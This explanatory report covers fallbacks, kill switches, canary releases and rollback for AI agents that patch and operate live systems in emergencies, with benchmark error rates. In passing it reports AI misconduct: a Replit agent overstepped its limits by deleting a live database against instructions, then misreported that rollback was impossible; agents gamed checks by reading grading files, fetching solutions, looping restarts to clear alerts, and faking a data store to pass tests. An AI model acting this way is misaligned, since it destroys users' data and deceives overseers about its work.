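# Fallbacks, kill switches and rollback for AI systems that write and deploy software in emergencies

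## What are these systems, and what does an emergency change?

Companies that run large online services now use AI systems to write software and to operate it. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it run commands and edit files, can read an alarm, trace it to a cause, write a fix and deploy it. During an outage or an attack it may do this within minutes, which leaves people little time to check the work. An emergency change is a change that people or agents make to live software under time pressure, skipping some of the usual review, testing or gradual release. A faulty one can do more harm than the original problem. Protection then depends on engineers having already set up ways to switch the new software off, run something simpler in its place and return to an earlier version. The risk of a wrong diagnosis or a bad patch is reason enough to have these controls, regardless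 of the much wider debate about whether AI systems might deliberately resist human control.

### Three kinds of system, and who approves what they do

An incident-response agent diagnoses a failure in a running system and tries to fix it, work that engineers call site reliability engineering (SRE). *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a reasonably representative test environment for this work. The agent queries performance measurements, searches logs, follows requests from one component to the next, and then runs commands that change the system. The tested pairings of agent and model fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures, so unsuccessful repairs are common.

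AWS DevOps Agent, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), starts investigating by itself when an alarm or ticket arrives, then proposes a repair plan (AWS, *Working with DevOps Agent*). In December 2025 AWS was still advising customers to give the agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026 the agent became able to change customers' systems. Takayama (2026) tested the new feature and quoted the rules from AWS's user guide in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The customer first creates a role, a set of permissions that limits what the agent can ever do. The ready-made role allows almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials, according to AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. But the agent must ask an operator to approve each change. It then receives temporary credentials only for that operation on those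 resources, and only if the operation is on a list AWS maintains. It will not delete a resource even if the operator has approved the deletion.

In Takayama's trial, these limits also blocked a sensible repair. The agent found that a database was unreachable because a firewall rule was missing, but it could not restore the rule because AWS's list did not include that operation. In another scenario, a network route was missing, and one click on Approve restored the service. AWS has since released a successor, AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), so these rules describe the product as it stood in August.

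Microsoft lets customers choose whether its Azure SRE Agent waits for an administrator to approve or deny a proposed action (Review mode) or acts first and reports afterwards (Autonomous mode). Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for incidents in production, the live systems that users depend on, and suggests two to four weeks of observation before a team lets the agent handle any familiar pattern alone. A new agent starts in Review, but an incident response plan, which governs what the agent does when an alarm fires, starts in Autonomous. A team that keeps the plan's default is therefore likely to have an agent that repairs live systems without asking for approval.

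Review mode also holds back only commands that change Azure infrastructure, while emails, chat messages and queries to outside data sources go ahead without approval. The Learn site version of Microsoft's *Run modes* says that an agent lacking permission for an action has to ask a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. A single approval can cover more than one effect. In an example Microsoft gave in February 2026, a web application had lost its database connection, and the agent restored it by enabling public network access and adding a firewall rule. This ended the outage but also changed how the database could be reached from outside, and the person approving the fix had to judge both effects.

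Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists Devin Oncall as a current product in its *Release notes*. Its *Introducing Auto-Triage* describes a related feature, in which Devin takes up new incident reports unprompted, tags the right engineer when it needs one, and opens a pull request if the fix is clear. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. A person normally has to merge it before it can reach the live service, though a team can set its repository to merge automatically. The Auto-Triage description does not establish what Devin Oncall may do directly to a running system.

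Smaller makers offer a similar choice. Middleware (2026) sells an agent with one mode that proposes a fix and another that applies it. According to Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, ResolveAI's on-call agent closes the incidents it can and calls an engineer only for the rest.

Other products find and patch security flaws before or during an attack. Katie Norton, an analyst at IDC, described their common routine as "scan, validate, fix, verify" in TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles*. AWS Continuum, which AWS previewed in June 2026, ranks flaws by factors such as whether attackers can reach the affected component. It then tries to reproduce the attack in an isolated environment before proposing a code patch, a permission change or a new network setting. According to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context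 and security, launches two services*, it starts in a learning mode that requires human sign-off, and teams can later switch it to an enforcement mode that applies defined fixes on its own. Cognition (2026) announced a similar system, Devin Security Swarm, which submits its patches as pull requests.

General coding agents belong in this group once somebody gives them production credentials, which give access to live systems. There may then be no approval screen, so the credentials alone limit what the agent can do. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to touch nothing. Metaview's *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-Powered observability* describes tighter limits. Engineers at the recruiting-software company gave the coding agent Devin the logs and a read-only copy of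 the database, and they merge its fixes themselves.

The categories are also starting to merge. AWS has published a pipeline in which DevOps Agent passes its plan to the coding agent Kiro, which edits the code and opens a pull request. Approving that request is the only human step between the alarm and the deployed fix. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, based only on its record in that class, so a good record with restarts would not justify more authority over databases.

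### How an ordinary change reaches users

Suppose a payment service runs on 1,000 servers and receives 10,000 requests a second. Normally 0.1% of the requests fail, or ten a second. Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the service, and an AI agent has a patch ready within minutes.

Outside an emergency, whoever writes a patch like this, human or agent, also explains its purpose. A colleague then reviews it for mistakes and for effects on parts of the system that the writer did not consider. Next, automated tests check that the new version handles known cases correctly, such as charging a valid card once and refusing an expired one.

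The next step is a canary release, in which a small share of machines or users get the new version and engineers or monitoring software compare its results with those of the old one. If ten of the 1,000 servers get the patch, they receive about 100 requests a second between them and should normally produce one failure every ten seconds. If the patch breaks every request, the service loses 100 requests a second instead of the 10,000 it would have lost had all the servers received the patch. A change's blast radius is the share of users, machines or data it can harm if it is faulty. Once the canary has run for a while without trouble, the full release follows, usually in widening steps over hours or days.

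Organisations often fall short of this even without an emergency. In the large codebases that Jarmak describes, the tests either take too long to run in full on every change or cover too little of the code, and reviewers were already scarce before agents added to their work.

### What an emergency shortens or removes

During an attack, review shrinks to one person's quick reading, a click on an approval button or, in an autonomous mode, nothing. Testing is limited to what can finish in time. For a security patch, the obvious test to keep is a replay of the attack. If the attack no longer succeeds, that is good evidence that the patch closes that route, but not that features such as refunds still work.

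The team may cut the canary stage from hours to minutes, or skip it and send the patch to all 1,000 servers at once. Configuration changes are particularly risky because they often go through the control plane (the systems that configure and command other systems, rather than serve users), which can reach a whole fleet in seconds. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 followed a hurried protective change sent this way.

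Delaying a patch is also risky. According to The Decoder, AWS justifies Continuum by arguing that specialised models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find flaws and map out attacks faster than defenders respond. In the payment service, 600,000 requests a minute pass through vulnerable software until the patch arrives. A one-hour canary on ten servers is the best way to limit the damage from a bad patch, but it leaves the other 990 servers open to attack for that hour.

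A rough calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let *p* be the probability that the patch is faulty, and *c* the probability that extra checking would catch the fault. The checking takes *t* minutes, during which the attack costs *A* per minute. A faulty patch costs *B* per minute for the *R* minutes until service recovers. Checking first is then worthwhile if

*c × p × B × R > A × t*

If a patch has a 10% chance of a fault, checks catch half of all faults, recovery takes 30 minutes, and a faulty patch does as much harm per minute as the attack, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute and a half. If the faulty patch does twenty times as much harm per minute as the attack, the break-even point moves to 30 minutes. These inputs are invented, and in a real emergency nobody knows *p* or *A* with any precision. The formula also leaves out lasting damage, such as corrupted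 payment records, which does not end when service returns. Still, it shows why preparation matters, because a team that can recover from a bad patch in three minutes can reasonably release sooner than a team that needs thirty.

### Noticing, stopping, replacing and undoing

Once a bad patch is live, a person or an automated system has four separate tasks, each with its own tools: notice the harm, stop it, replace the broken service with a working one, and undo what the patch has already done.

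Noticing a problem relies on measurements such as the failure rate, and on comparisons like the one in a canary release. Stopping it relies on a kill switch, a control that engineers prepare in advance to disable a function, a release or an agent without new code. A kill switch can be as simple as a feature flag, a setting that running software reads to turn a piece of code on or off. AWS has connected DevOps Agent to LaunchDarkly, a service that manages such flags, so that during an incident the agent can look up their current state and recommend what to switch. Delta Air Lines built a kill switch for the agents themselves. MarketBeat reports that it blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

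A fallback is the simpler or older system that takes over when something is switched off. For example, the payment service might accept payments into a queue and process them later.

The first step in undoing a change is rollback, which returns software, configuration or data to an earlier recorded version. Program code is usually easy to roll back because the old version still exists. State is harder to roll back. It is the data a system keeps between requests, such as database contents, queues and caches, and it can be restored only if somebody recorded an earlier copy, called a checkpoint. Rollback also cannot reverse effects outside the system. If a patch charged customers twice, restoring the old database does not return their money, so the company needs to issue refunds. A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one that cannot be erased.

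Success at one task can leave the others undone or make matters worse. Switching off the payment patch stops the double charges, but it doesn't refund anyone, and it reopens the hole that the attackers were using. Vanlightly also asks who should carry out the repair, and the Replit case shows why this matters. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back.

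### The parts of recovery time

Recovery time runs from the start of harm until service is restored. It has four stages: noticing the problem, deciding how to respond, acting, and recovering. Deciding includes finding the cause, choosing a response and waiting for approval. During the recovering stage, servers restart, caches refill and queues drain.

Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026) reports that complex incidents among its own customers take 10 minutes to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to remediate. Snowflake sells a product for this work, so the figures deserve some caution. By these figures, investigation takes more than 80% of the total time, and it is also the stage that agents shorten most directly. Metaview's engineers had been spending 30 to 45 minutes on each incident, nearly all of it collecting logs and records. If an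 agent cut Snowflake's 120 minutes to 10, the total would fall from 145 minutes to 35. Detection and remediation would take 25 of those, so speeding up the investigation further would save little.

Recovery can also improve a great deal without autonomous repair. The game publisher Krafton cut its average detection time from 8.8 minutes to 1.6 and its mean time to repair from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim credited the company's in-house response platform, with its clear records of code ownership and incident severity. Krafton uses AI only to assist responders, because Kim considers it too risky to let AI take a wrong action that is hard to roll back.

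Suppose that the payment patch goes to all 1,000 servers and raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 5%. The service then fails 500 requests a second instead of ten, or 29,400 extra failures a minute. If the team takes two minutes to notice, five to decide and one to act, and the servers take four to recover, the extra failures come to at most about 350,000, and somewhat fewer if the failure rate falls gradually during the recovery. A kill switch that acts in ten seconds instead of a minute would prevent about 24,500 of them, while halving the time to decide would prevent 73,500.

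## How often do urgent and AI-written fixes go wrong?

Whether to release a patch at once or check it first depends heavily on *p*, the probability that the patch is faulty. Direct measurements of *p* are hard to find for patches that AI agents write and release in real emergencies. An estimate therefore has to start from human fixes, which researchers have studied for much longer, and from tests of AI systems under artificial conditions.

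### Fixes written by people

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were wrong and affected users. Concurrency bugs, which occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix correctly, and 39% of their fixes were wrong. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have been part of the problem, since 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. An engineer or agent handling an outage at night often has to change unfamiliar code too.

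Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the same fix. A follow-up may mean that the first fix failed, but it may also just add a test or documentation, so they examined 50 randomly chosen cases by hand. In 26 of these, the first fix had only partly fixed the vulnerability, and in 17 it had introduced a new error; four cases had both problems. These results imply that, across the whole collection, about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% broke something. Allowing for the overlap, roughly 11% had at least one of these faults.

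The true rates are probably higher. Li and Paxson could find only follow-ups that named the earlier fix or the vulnerability, and some fixes were too recent for their faults to have been discovered. They also excluded 242 vulnerabilities whose fixes all arrived within 24 hours, assuming that the developers had split one repair into several parts. That assumption is sensible for ordinary development, but it would also exclude a bad emergency patch that its developer corrected within hours.

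Broken fixes took a median of 33 days to correct, while incomplete ones took about six months, probably because users complain when a feature stops working, but an incompletely fixed vulnerability goes unnoticed until somebody attacks it. The median security fix in the study changed only seven lines of code, so a small patch isn't guaranteed to be safe.

### The Log4j hot patch

In December 2021 attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging software Log4j. On 12 December AWS released a hot patch, which injects a fix into a running program. Administrators could use it to protect an application before a repaired version was ready. According to AWS's *Reported Apache Log4j Hotpatch Issues* (2022), the hot patch was meant to give them time to patch their systems fully.

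The patching service looked for any running program called "java", including programs inside containers, which isolate applications that share a machine. To patch a container, the service ran the container's own "java" program with full administrator rights and without the usual restrictions. An attacker who controlled a container could therefore add a malicious program named "java", wait for the service to run it, and take over the whole machine. This worked even if the container had no Java applications.

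Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the problem on 20 December (Avrahami 2022, *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation*). By then AWS's own version of Linux had been installing the hot patch automatically alongside Java for three days. AWS released a first set of fixes on 23 December, and four days later the researchers reported ways around them. AWS released the final versions on 19 April 2022, about four months after the original patch.

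The hot patch was probably still worth releasing. Avrahami credits it with helping to stop countless attacks, and he told anyone still exposed to Log4Shell to deal with that first. The new holes were also harder to exploit than Log4Shell, because an attacker first needed a foothold on the machine. Leaving the patch in place was the worse mistake. Administrators no longer needed it once they had properly repaired Log4j, but Avrahami points out that they had little reason to remove it. If emergency changes had expiry dates, somebody would at least have to decide whether to keep them.

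### AI-written patches in DARPA's competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years and announced the results of the final in August 2025. Teams built systems that found and repaired security flaws in open-source software without human help. The teams could not interact with their systems after installing them.

Most of the flaws in the final were synthetic, planted by the organisers. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the teams' systems together found 54 synthetic flaws across 63 challenges and patched 43. DARPA reports these results as 86% and 68%, which match 54 and 43 out of 63. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams had identified, but 43 of 54 would be 80%. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the results announcement, uses a base of 70 known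 flaws, which lowers the patched share to 61%. All of these figures are well above the 25% that DARPA reported patched in the semifinal a year earlier.

The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. That is fast, but the payment service from the earlier example would handle 27 million requests in that time. Each successful task cost about $152 on average, but that figure covers proofs that a flaw existed and reports on flaws as well as patches.

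The organisers checked patches more strictly than most companies could during an attack. In the competition's Java tasks, each flaw came with an input that triggered it and tests of the program's normal functions, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). A patch had to stop that input from triggering the flaw and keep those functions intact. The organisers also validated the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), so a patch that passed both checks could still fail.

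The systems had more trouble with real flaws that nobody had planted. They found 18 of them (12 in Java code and six in C) and produced 11 patches, all for Java. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that success with planted flaws carries over to every language and every real bug.

The totals also omit the share of submitted patches that were wrong, because they count only the flaws that at least one system repaired. In an emergency, a team that runs one system and has to decide on one patch needs that system's error rate, which could be much worse than the combined result suggests.

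### Why passing tests does not settle correctness

Tests check only the cases that somebody thought of. Suppose attackers crash the payment service by entering a cardholder name of 5,000 characters. An agent writes a patch that rejects names of 5,000 characters or more. The same attack now fails and every existing test passes, but a name of 4,900 characters still crashes the service. A better patch might fix the name field completely but miss the address field, which uses a copy of the same faulty code. A third might cut every name to 20 characters, which stops the attack but makes banks refuse payments from customers with longer names.

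Human developers make the same mistakes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) traces incomplete fixes to developers being misled by the surface symptoms of a crash, overlooking similar modules or introducing a new logic error.

Letting an agent retry until the tests pass makes this worse for difficult bugs. Suppose each attempt has a probability *a* of being right and a probability *b* of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. Any other attempt fails the tests, and the agent tries again. The patch it finally submits is then wrong with probability

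*b / (a + b)*

For an easy bug with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05, that is about 8%. For a hard bug with *a* = 0.1, it is 33%, even though the tests let through wrong patches at the same rate. These inputs are invented, but a patch that took many attempts probably deserves a closer look than one that passed the first time.

Patches can also break functions that worked before. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, gave 100 real bug reports to a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. Of the 86 patches it produced, 26 (30%) broke at least one test that had previously passed, and three broke every such test. Leading models are far more capable, so the 30% is not an estimate of their error rate.

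When the researchers told the agent to write tests before code, the share of broken tests rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. When they also gave it a list of the existing tests that its change might affect, the share fell to 1.8%. About as many patches as before still broke at least one test, 25 compared with 26, but they broke far fewer tests. A team with ten minutes for testing could use such a list to decide which tests to run first.

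Alonso and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. Some of those rejections may be for style rather than errors, so the share of faulty patches could be well below half.

Clark and colleagues repeat a higher-profile claim, that 43% of AI-written code changes get past testing and cause problems in live services, but the evidence for it is weaker. The figure comes from a survey, which VentureBeat reported under a headline about changes that "need debugging in production". Survey answers are not a count of failures, and a change can need debugging without having harmed any users.

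### How well agents repair live systems

SREGym, the test environment that Clark and colleagues built, grades both diagnosis and repair. Each of its 90 problems starts with a fault that the researchers introduce into a working application, such as a social network or a hotel-booking site. The applications run on Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and restarts programs across a group of machines. Some faults are simple, such as a wrong network port, while others are deep in the system, such as intermittent errors when reading from a disk.

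Each agent attempted each problem three times, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. In each attempt, the agent first submitted a written diagnosis, which a language model graded using nine yes-or-no questions. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's grading matched a human expert's 95% of the time. The agent then tried to repair the system, and automated checks tested whether the fault was gone and the service was healthy again.

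The researchers ran the problems with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances that were unrelated to the fault and went away by themselves. They injected two kinds of disturbance every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. Stratus is an agent designed for this work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, noise | Diagnosed and repaired, no noise | Diagnosed and repaired, noise |
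|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every pairing, but only Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 became much worse at repairs. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was investigating. A real emergency is likely to be noisier than these runs, since users, engineers and other agents all act on the system at once.

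The agents also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Of the 90 problems, 34 came from older benchmarks and 13 involved kinds of failure that those benchmarks lacked. Without noise, Codex both diagnosed and repaired 57.8% of the older problems but only 15.4% of the new kinds. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% to 17.9%, and Claude Code from 60.8% to 28.2%. Claude Code's repair rate on its own did not fall, so its drop came mainly from failing to identify the cause. Each agent had only 39 runs on the 13 problems, so chance could account for some of the differences. Claude Code, for example, scored better on the new kinds of failure with noise than without it.

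In the disk-error problem, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. The agents also struggled with self-sustaining overloads, and none identified both of the causes that interact in these failures. In one such problem, a brief slowdown makes requests time out, the software retries each one up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the slowdown has passed.

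A correct diagnosis helps an agent repair a system, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. Agents repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. In some of the runs where a repair followed a wrong diagnosis, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted and kept trying new ideas. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Stratus can undo an attempt before it tries the next, and Clark and colleagues credit this for its high repair rate. Without an undo mechanism, failed attempts may leave changes in the live system.

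It is also harder to know whether a repair will last when the agent doesn't understand the fault. Clark and colleagues point to an older benchmark, ITBench, in which an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems just by restarting components in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the fault in place. SREGym's checks avoid this problem by examining the system itself. But its scores do not separate harmless failures from attempts that made things worse, so a 21.5% failure rate does not mean that *p* is 0.215.

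### Results from newer models

SREGym's published results predate several stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of agent and model, some with these models, on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each task. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which had the best combined score in SREGym, came 16th and completed 36% of its attempts perfectly. With Fable 5, the same agent came first and completed 78% perfectly. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but SREGym very likely understates what current agents can do.

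Even so, the best agent left something wrong or unfinished in more than a fifth of its attempts. A quick look at the service would miss the most common omissions. Across all pairings, 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked again passed, compared with 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart. Only 38.9% of cleanup checks passed, although those came from just two tasks.

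Some attempts did new damage. In one task, agents restored trust between servers but left another server unreachable. In another, agents had to recover a database from its log of recent writes, and opening the database before copying the log could destroy the records they needed. In 13 of the 18 pairings, at least one attempt made this mistake. An agent can therefore cause permanent loss while it is still investigating, before it applies a fix.

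The scores may be slightly too high. Gao and colleagues found that agents searched for the grading files and that one pairing fetched the published solution twice. They disclosed this behaviour but kept those results in the scores.

### When to deploy and when to wait

A team can combine these error rates with the cost of delay in a simple rule. Deploying now beats waiting if

*p × d × R < h × L × W*

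As before, *p* is the chance that the fix is bad and *R* is the recovery time in minutes. A bad fix does *d* of damage per minute, *h* is the chance per minute that an attack succeeds, *L* is the loss if it does, and *W* is the delay in minutes.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, within the range that Yin and colleagues found for human fixes. Suppose also that a bad fix costs $20,000 a minute, the chance of a successful attack is 0.001 a minute, and a successful attack would cost $5 million. Waiting an hour for more checks then has an expected cost of about $300,000. If the team can recover in 10 minutes, the expected cost of a bad fix is $40,000, so the team should deploy. If recovery takes 120 minutes, the expected cost is $480,000, so the team should wait. The two options break even at a recovery time of 75 minutes.

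If recovery takes ten minutes, the exact error rate hardly matters, since even *p* = 0.5 gives a cost of only $100,000. If it takes two hours, the decision changes at *p* = 0.125. That is between Li and Paxson's 5% for security fixes that broke something and Yin and colleagues' 15% to 24% for operating-system fixes, so that team can't decide from the published rates alone.

If an hour of checks catches only half of the bad fixes, waiting avoids $240,000 of expected damage rather than $480,000, so the team with the two-hour recovery should deploy without waiting after all. The rule also leaves out the chance that the fix fails to stop the attack. If that chance is 7%, deploying an hour earlier saves about $279,000 instead of $300,000.

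Like the earlier formula, the rule fails when a bad fix could do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A team could add the expected loss to the left side. For example, a 1% chance of destroying records worth $50 million adds $500,000, which outweighs the cost of waiting however quickly the service can return. But nobody can estimate that 1% reliably during an attack, and an average cost is a poor guide when a single loss could close the company. It is then safer to look for a response the team can reverse, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, even if that loses some business for an hour.

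## How is a bad change noticed before it spreads?

When an emergency cuts testing and review short, the first thorough check on a change may be a staged release, which starts with a canary group. It can expose faults that nobody thought to test for, as long as they affect something the team measures and appear before the release moves to the next stage.

### The steps of a staged release

In the payment service, the team first picks ten of the 1,000 servers to receive the patch, called the canary group, and ten to keep the old version for comparison. Both groups receive the same kind of traffic. Failures rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to the patch. If a card network briefly malfunctions, payments fail more often in both groups, and the difference between them stays small. A team that compared the canary group only with its own record from an hour earlier would wrongly blame the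 patch.

Before the release, the team chooses health measures, such as the failure rate, response time, memory use and number of completed payments, sets a limit for each, and decides how long to watch them. If a measure crosses its limit during that time, the release software halts the release or restores the old version, ideally without waiting for a person. Otherwise the patch goes to perhaps 10% of the servers, then half, then all.

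Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds two rules that are especially important when an agent wrote the change: somebody must have explicit authority to stop the canary, and the new version must stay fixed while the canary runs. If an agent improves its patch during the canary, the waiting time has to start again, because the version that looked healthy is no longer the one being released.

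### How much traffic a canary needs

The ten canary servers receive 1% of the traffic, or 6,000 requests a minute. With the old version, 0.1% of those fail, or about six a minute. Suppose the patch raises the failure rate to 0.5%, or about 30 a minute. The counts vary by chance, but if failures are independent, a healthy canary reaches 16 in only about one minute out of 2,000, and the faulty one falls short of 16 in about one minute out of 500. An alarm set at 16 failures a minute is therefore nearly always right and usually catches this fault within a minute. By then the patch has caused about 24 extra failures, compared with 2,400 if it had gone to every server.

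Rare faults take much longer to find. If a fault hits one request in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is about

*1 − e^(−n / 100,000)*

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, *n* has to be about 300,000, which takes the canary 50 minutes. The other 99% of the servers stay open to attack during that time. Seeing the fault once may not be enough, because the canary also produces about 300 ordinary failures in those 50 minutes. The three or so that the fault adds will go unnoticed unless they look different, for instance because they come with a new error message.

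A larger canary is faster. With 10% of the traffic, it receives the same 300,000 requests in five minutes, but a patch that breaks everything would lose 1,000 requests a second instead of 100. A team in a hurry can run the patch on ten servers for one minute to catch gross faults, then on 100 servers for five minutes. Adding servers doesn't reveal slow faults any sooner, though. If a memory leak takes six hours to crash a server, the team won't see a crash until then.

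### Watching a canary continuously

If monitoring software checks a healthy canary every minute, and each check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is about 3%. Lonkar warns teams against repeatedly checking a statistical limit that is valid for only one look.

Sequential tests avoid the problem because they stay valid however often the software checks the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops such a test for counts of events, such as errors or successful sign-ins. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes sequential canary tests at Netflix that let software stop a bad canary automatically while controlling the false-alarm rate.

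In a simplified version, the canary and comparison groups are the same size, so if the patch is harmless, each new failure is equally likely to come from either group. The software starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 5/3 for each failure in the canary group and by 1/3 for each failure in the comparison group. The two multipliers average 1, so with a harmless patch the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000.

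If the patch raises failures fivefold, five out of six failures come from the canary group. The score then typically passes 1,000 after about 30 failures, or around 50 seconds. If the patch breaks every request, the score passes 1,000 after 14 failures in a row, which the canary produces in a fraction of a second.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can stop a lot of good changes if bad ones are rare. Suppose a company makes 500 changes a day, of which 2% are bad. Its detector catches 95% of the bad changes and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. On an average day, it reverts 9.5 of the 10 bad changes and 9.8 of the 490 good ones, so about half of its alarms are false. For nine out of ten alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of good changes.

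The same detector's alarms are more likely to be correct for emergency changes, because more of those changes are bad. If 20% are faulty, 92% of the alarms are correct. But a false alarm does more harm in an emergency, because reverting a good security patch reopens the hole. When the signal is weak, halting the release is often a better automatic response than reverting, since the patch stays on the servers that already have it while somebody investigates. A strong signal, such as every request failing, justifies an immediate revert.

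A change to shared code is more likely to set off a false alarm because many services check it. In an analysis of 500,000 code changes, the ride-hailing company Uber found that 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. If each service runs its own independent check with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a harmless change has an 18% chance of setting off at least one alarm across 100 services and an 86% chance across 1,000. Ignoring single alarms is unsafe, because Uber also notes that some of the services where a problem appears may not detect it automatically.

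### Microsoft's Gandalf and a recent successor

Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to decide which releases to stop in its Azure cloud. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and that about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one on the same day. Gandalf therefore had to identify which release, if any, had caused a problem.

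Gandalf first forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and looks for counts far outside the forecast. It then uses timing as evidence of whether a release is to blame, which is more likely if the faults appeared on a machine soon after the release and less likely if they were already there. It also checks whether most of the affected machines received the release. Finally, it estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects and decides whether that is serious enough to halt the release.

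Gandalf runs a fast analysis that covers the hour before and after each release and gives an answer in about five minutes. It also runs a slower one that takes about three hours and covers 30 days, because some faults appear late. One network update caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after release, and Gandalf still traced them to that update.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in releases to the software that runs customers' machines. It was right in 92.4% of its alarms, and no bad release caused a high-impact incident. For the control plane, it checked more than 1,200 regional releases and raised 39 alarms, two of which were false. It missed two real problems, so it caught 37 out of 39, or 95%. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all releases in which Gandalf did not miss a problem. The false-alarm rate was low, at about 0.17% of good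 releases.

These are Microsoft's own figures, and they can include only faults that somebody eventually discovered. Poor data caused both misses. The logs were incomplete in one case, and in the other the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error.

Engineers did not always believe Gandalf's alarms. In one case, a team insisted that its update had not caused the failures, and the release manager overrode Gandalf. Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, and the team then found that its update had caused them. For the urgent patches against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, Microsoft tuned Gandalf to miss as few problems as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate them. A company without spare engineers might not be able to do the same.

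*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes a newer system that compares a test group with a control group and applies different checks at different stages. The system shows each check's owners how often the check's alarms are right and what share of bad changes it catches. The owners can fix a check that mostly stops good changes before engineers learn to ignore it.

### Faults that health measures miss

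Some faults leave the usual measures unchanged or even improve them. Suppose an agent's patch makes the payment service skip checking card security codes. Fewer payments fail, so the canary looks healthier than the comparison group. The failure rate would probably not have revealed the flaw in the Log4j hot patch either, because the flaw did nothing until an attacker used it.

Silent data corruption is similar. If a patch records the wrong amount for one payment in 100,000, every request still returns success. After the full release, the service would corrupt about six records a minute, or more than 8,000 a day, until somebody compared its records with the bank's.

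*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent made the store six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. The researchers had not thought to specify that a store must keep what clients give it. With real customers' data, the program would have returned wrong answers quickly and without any error messages.

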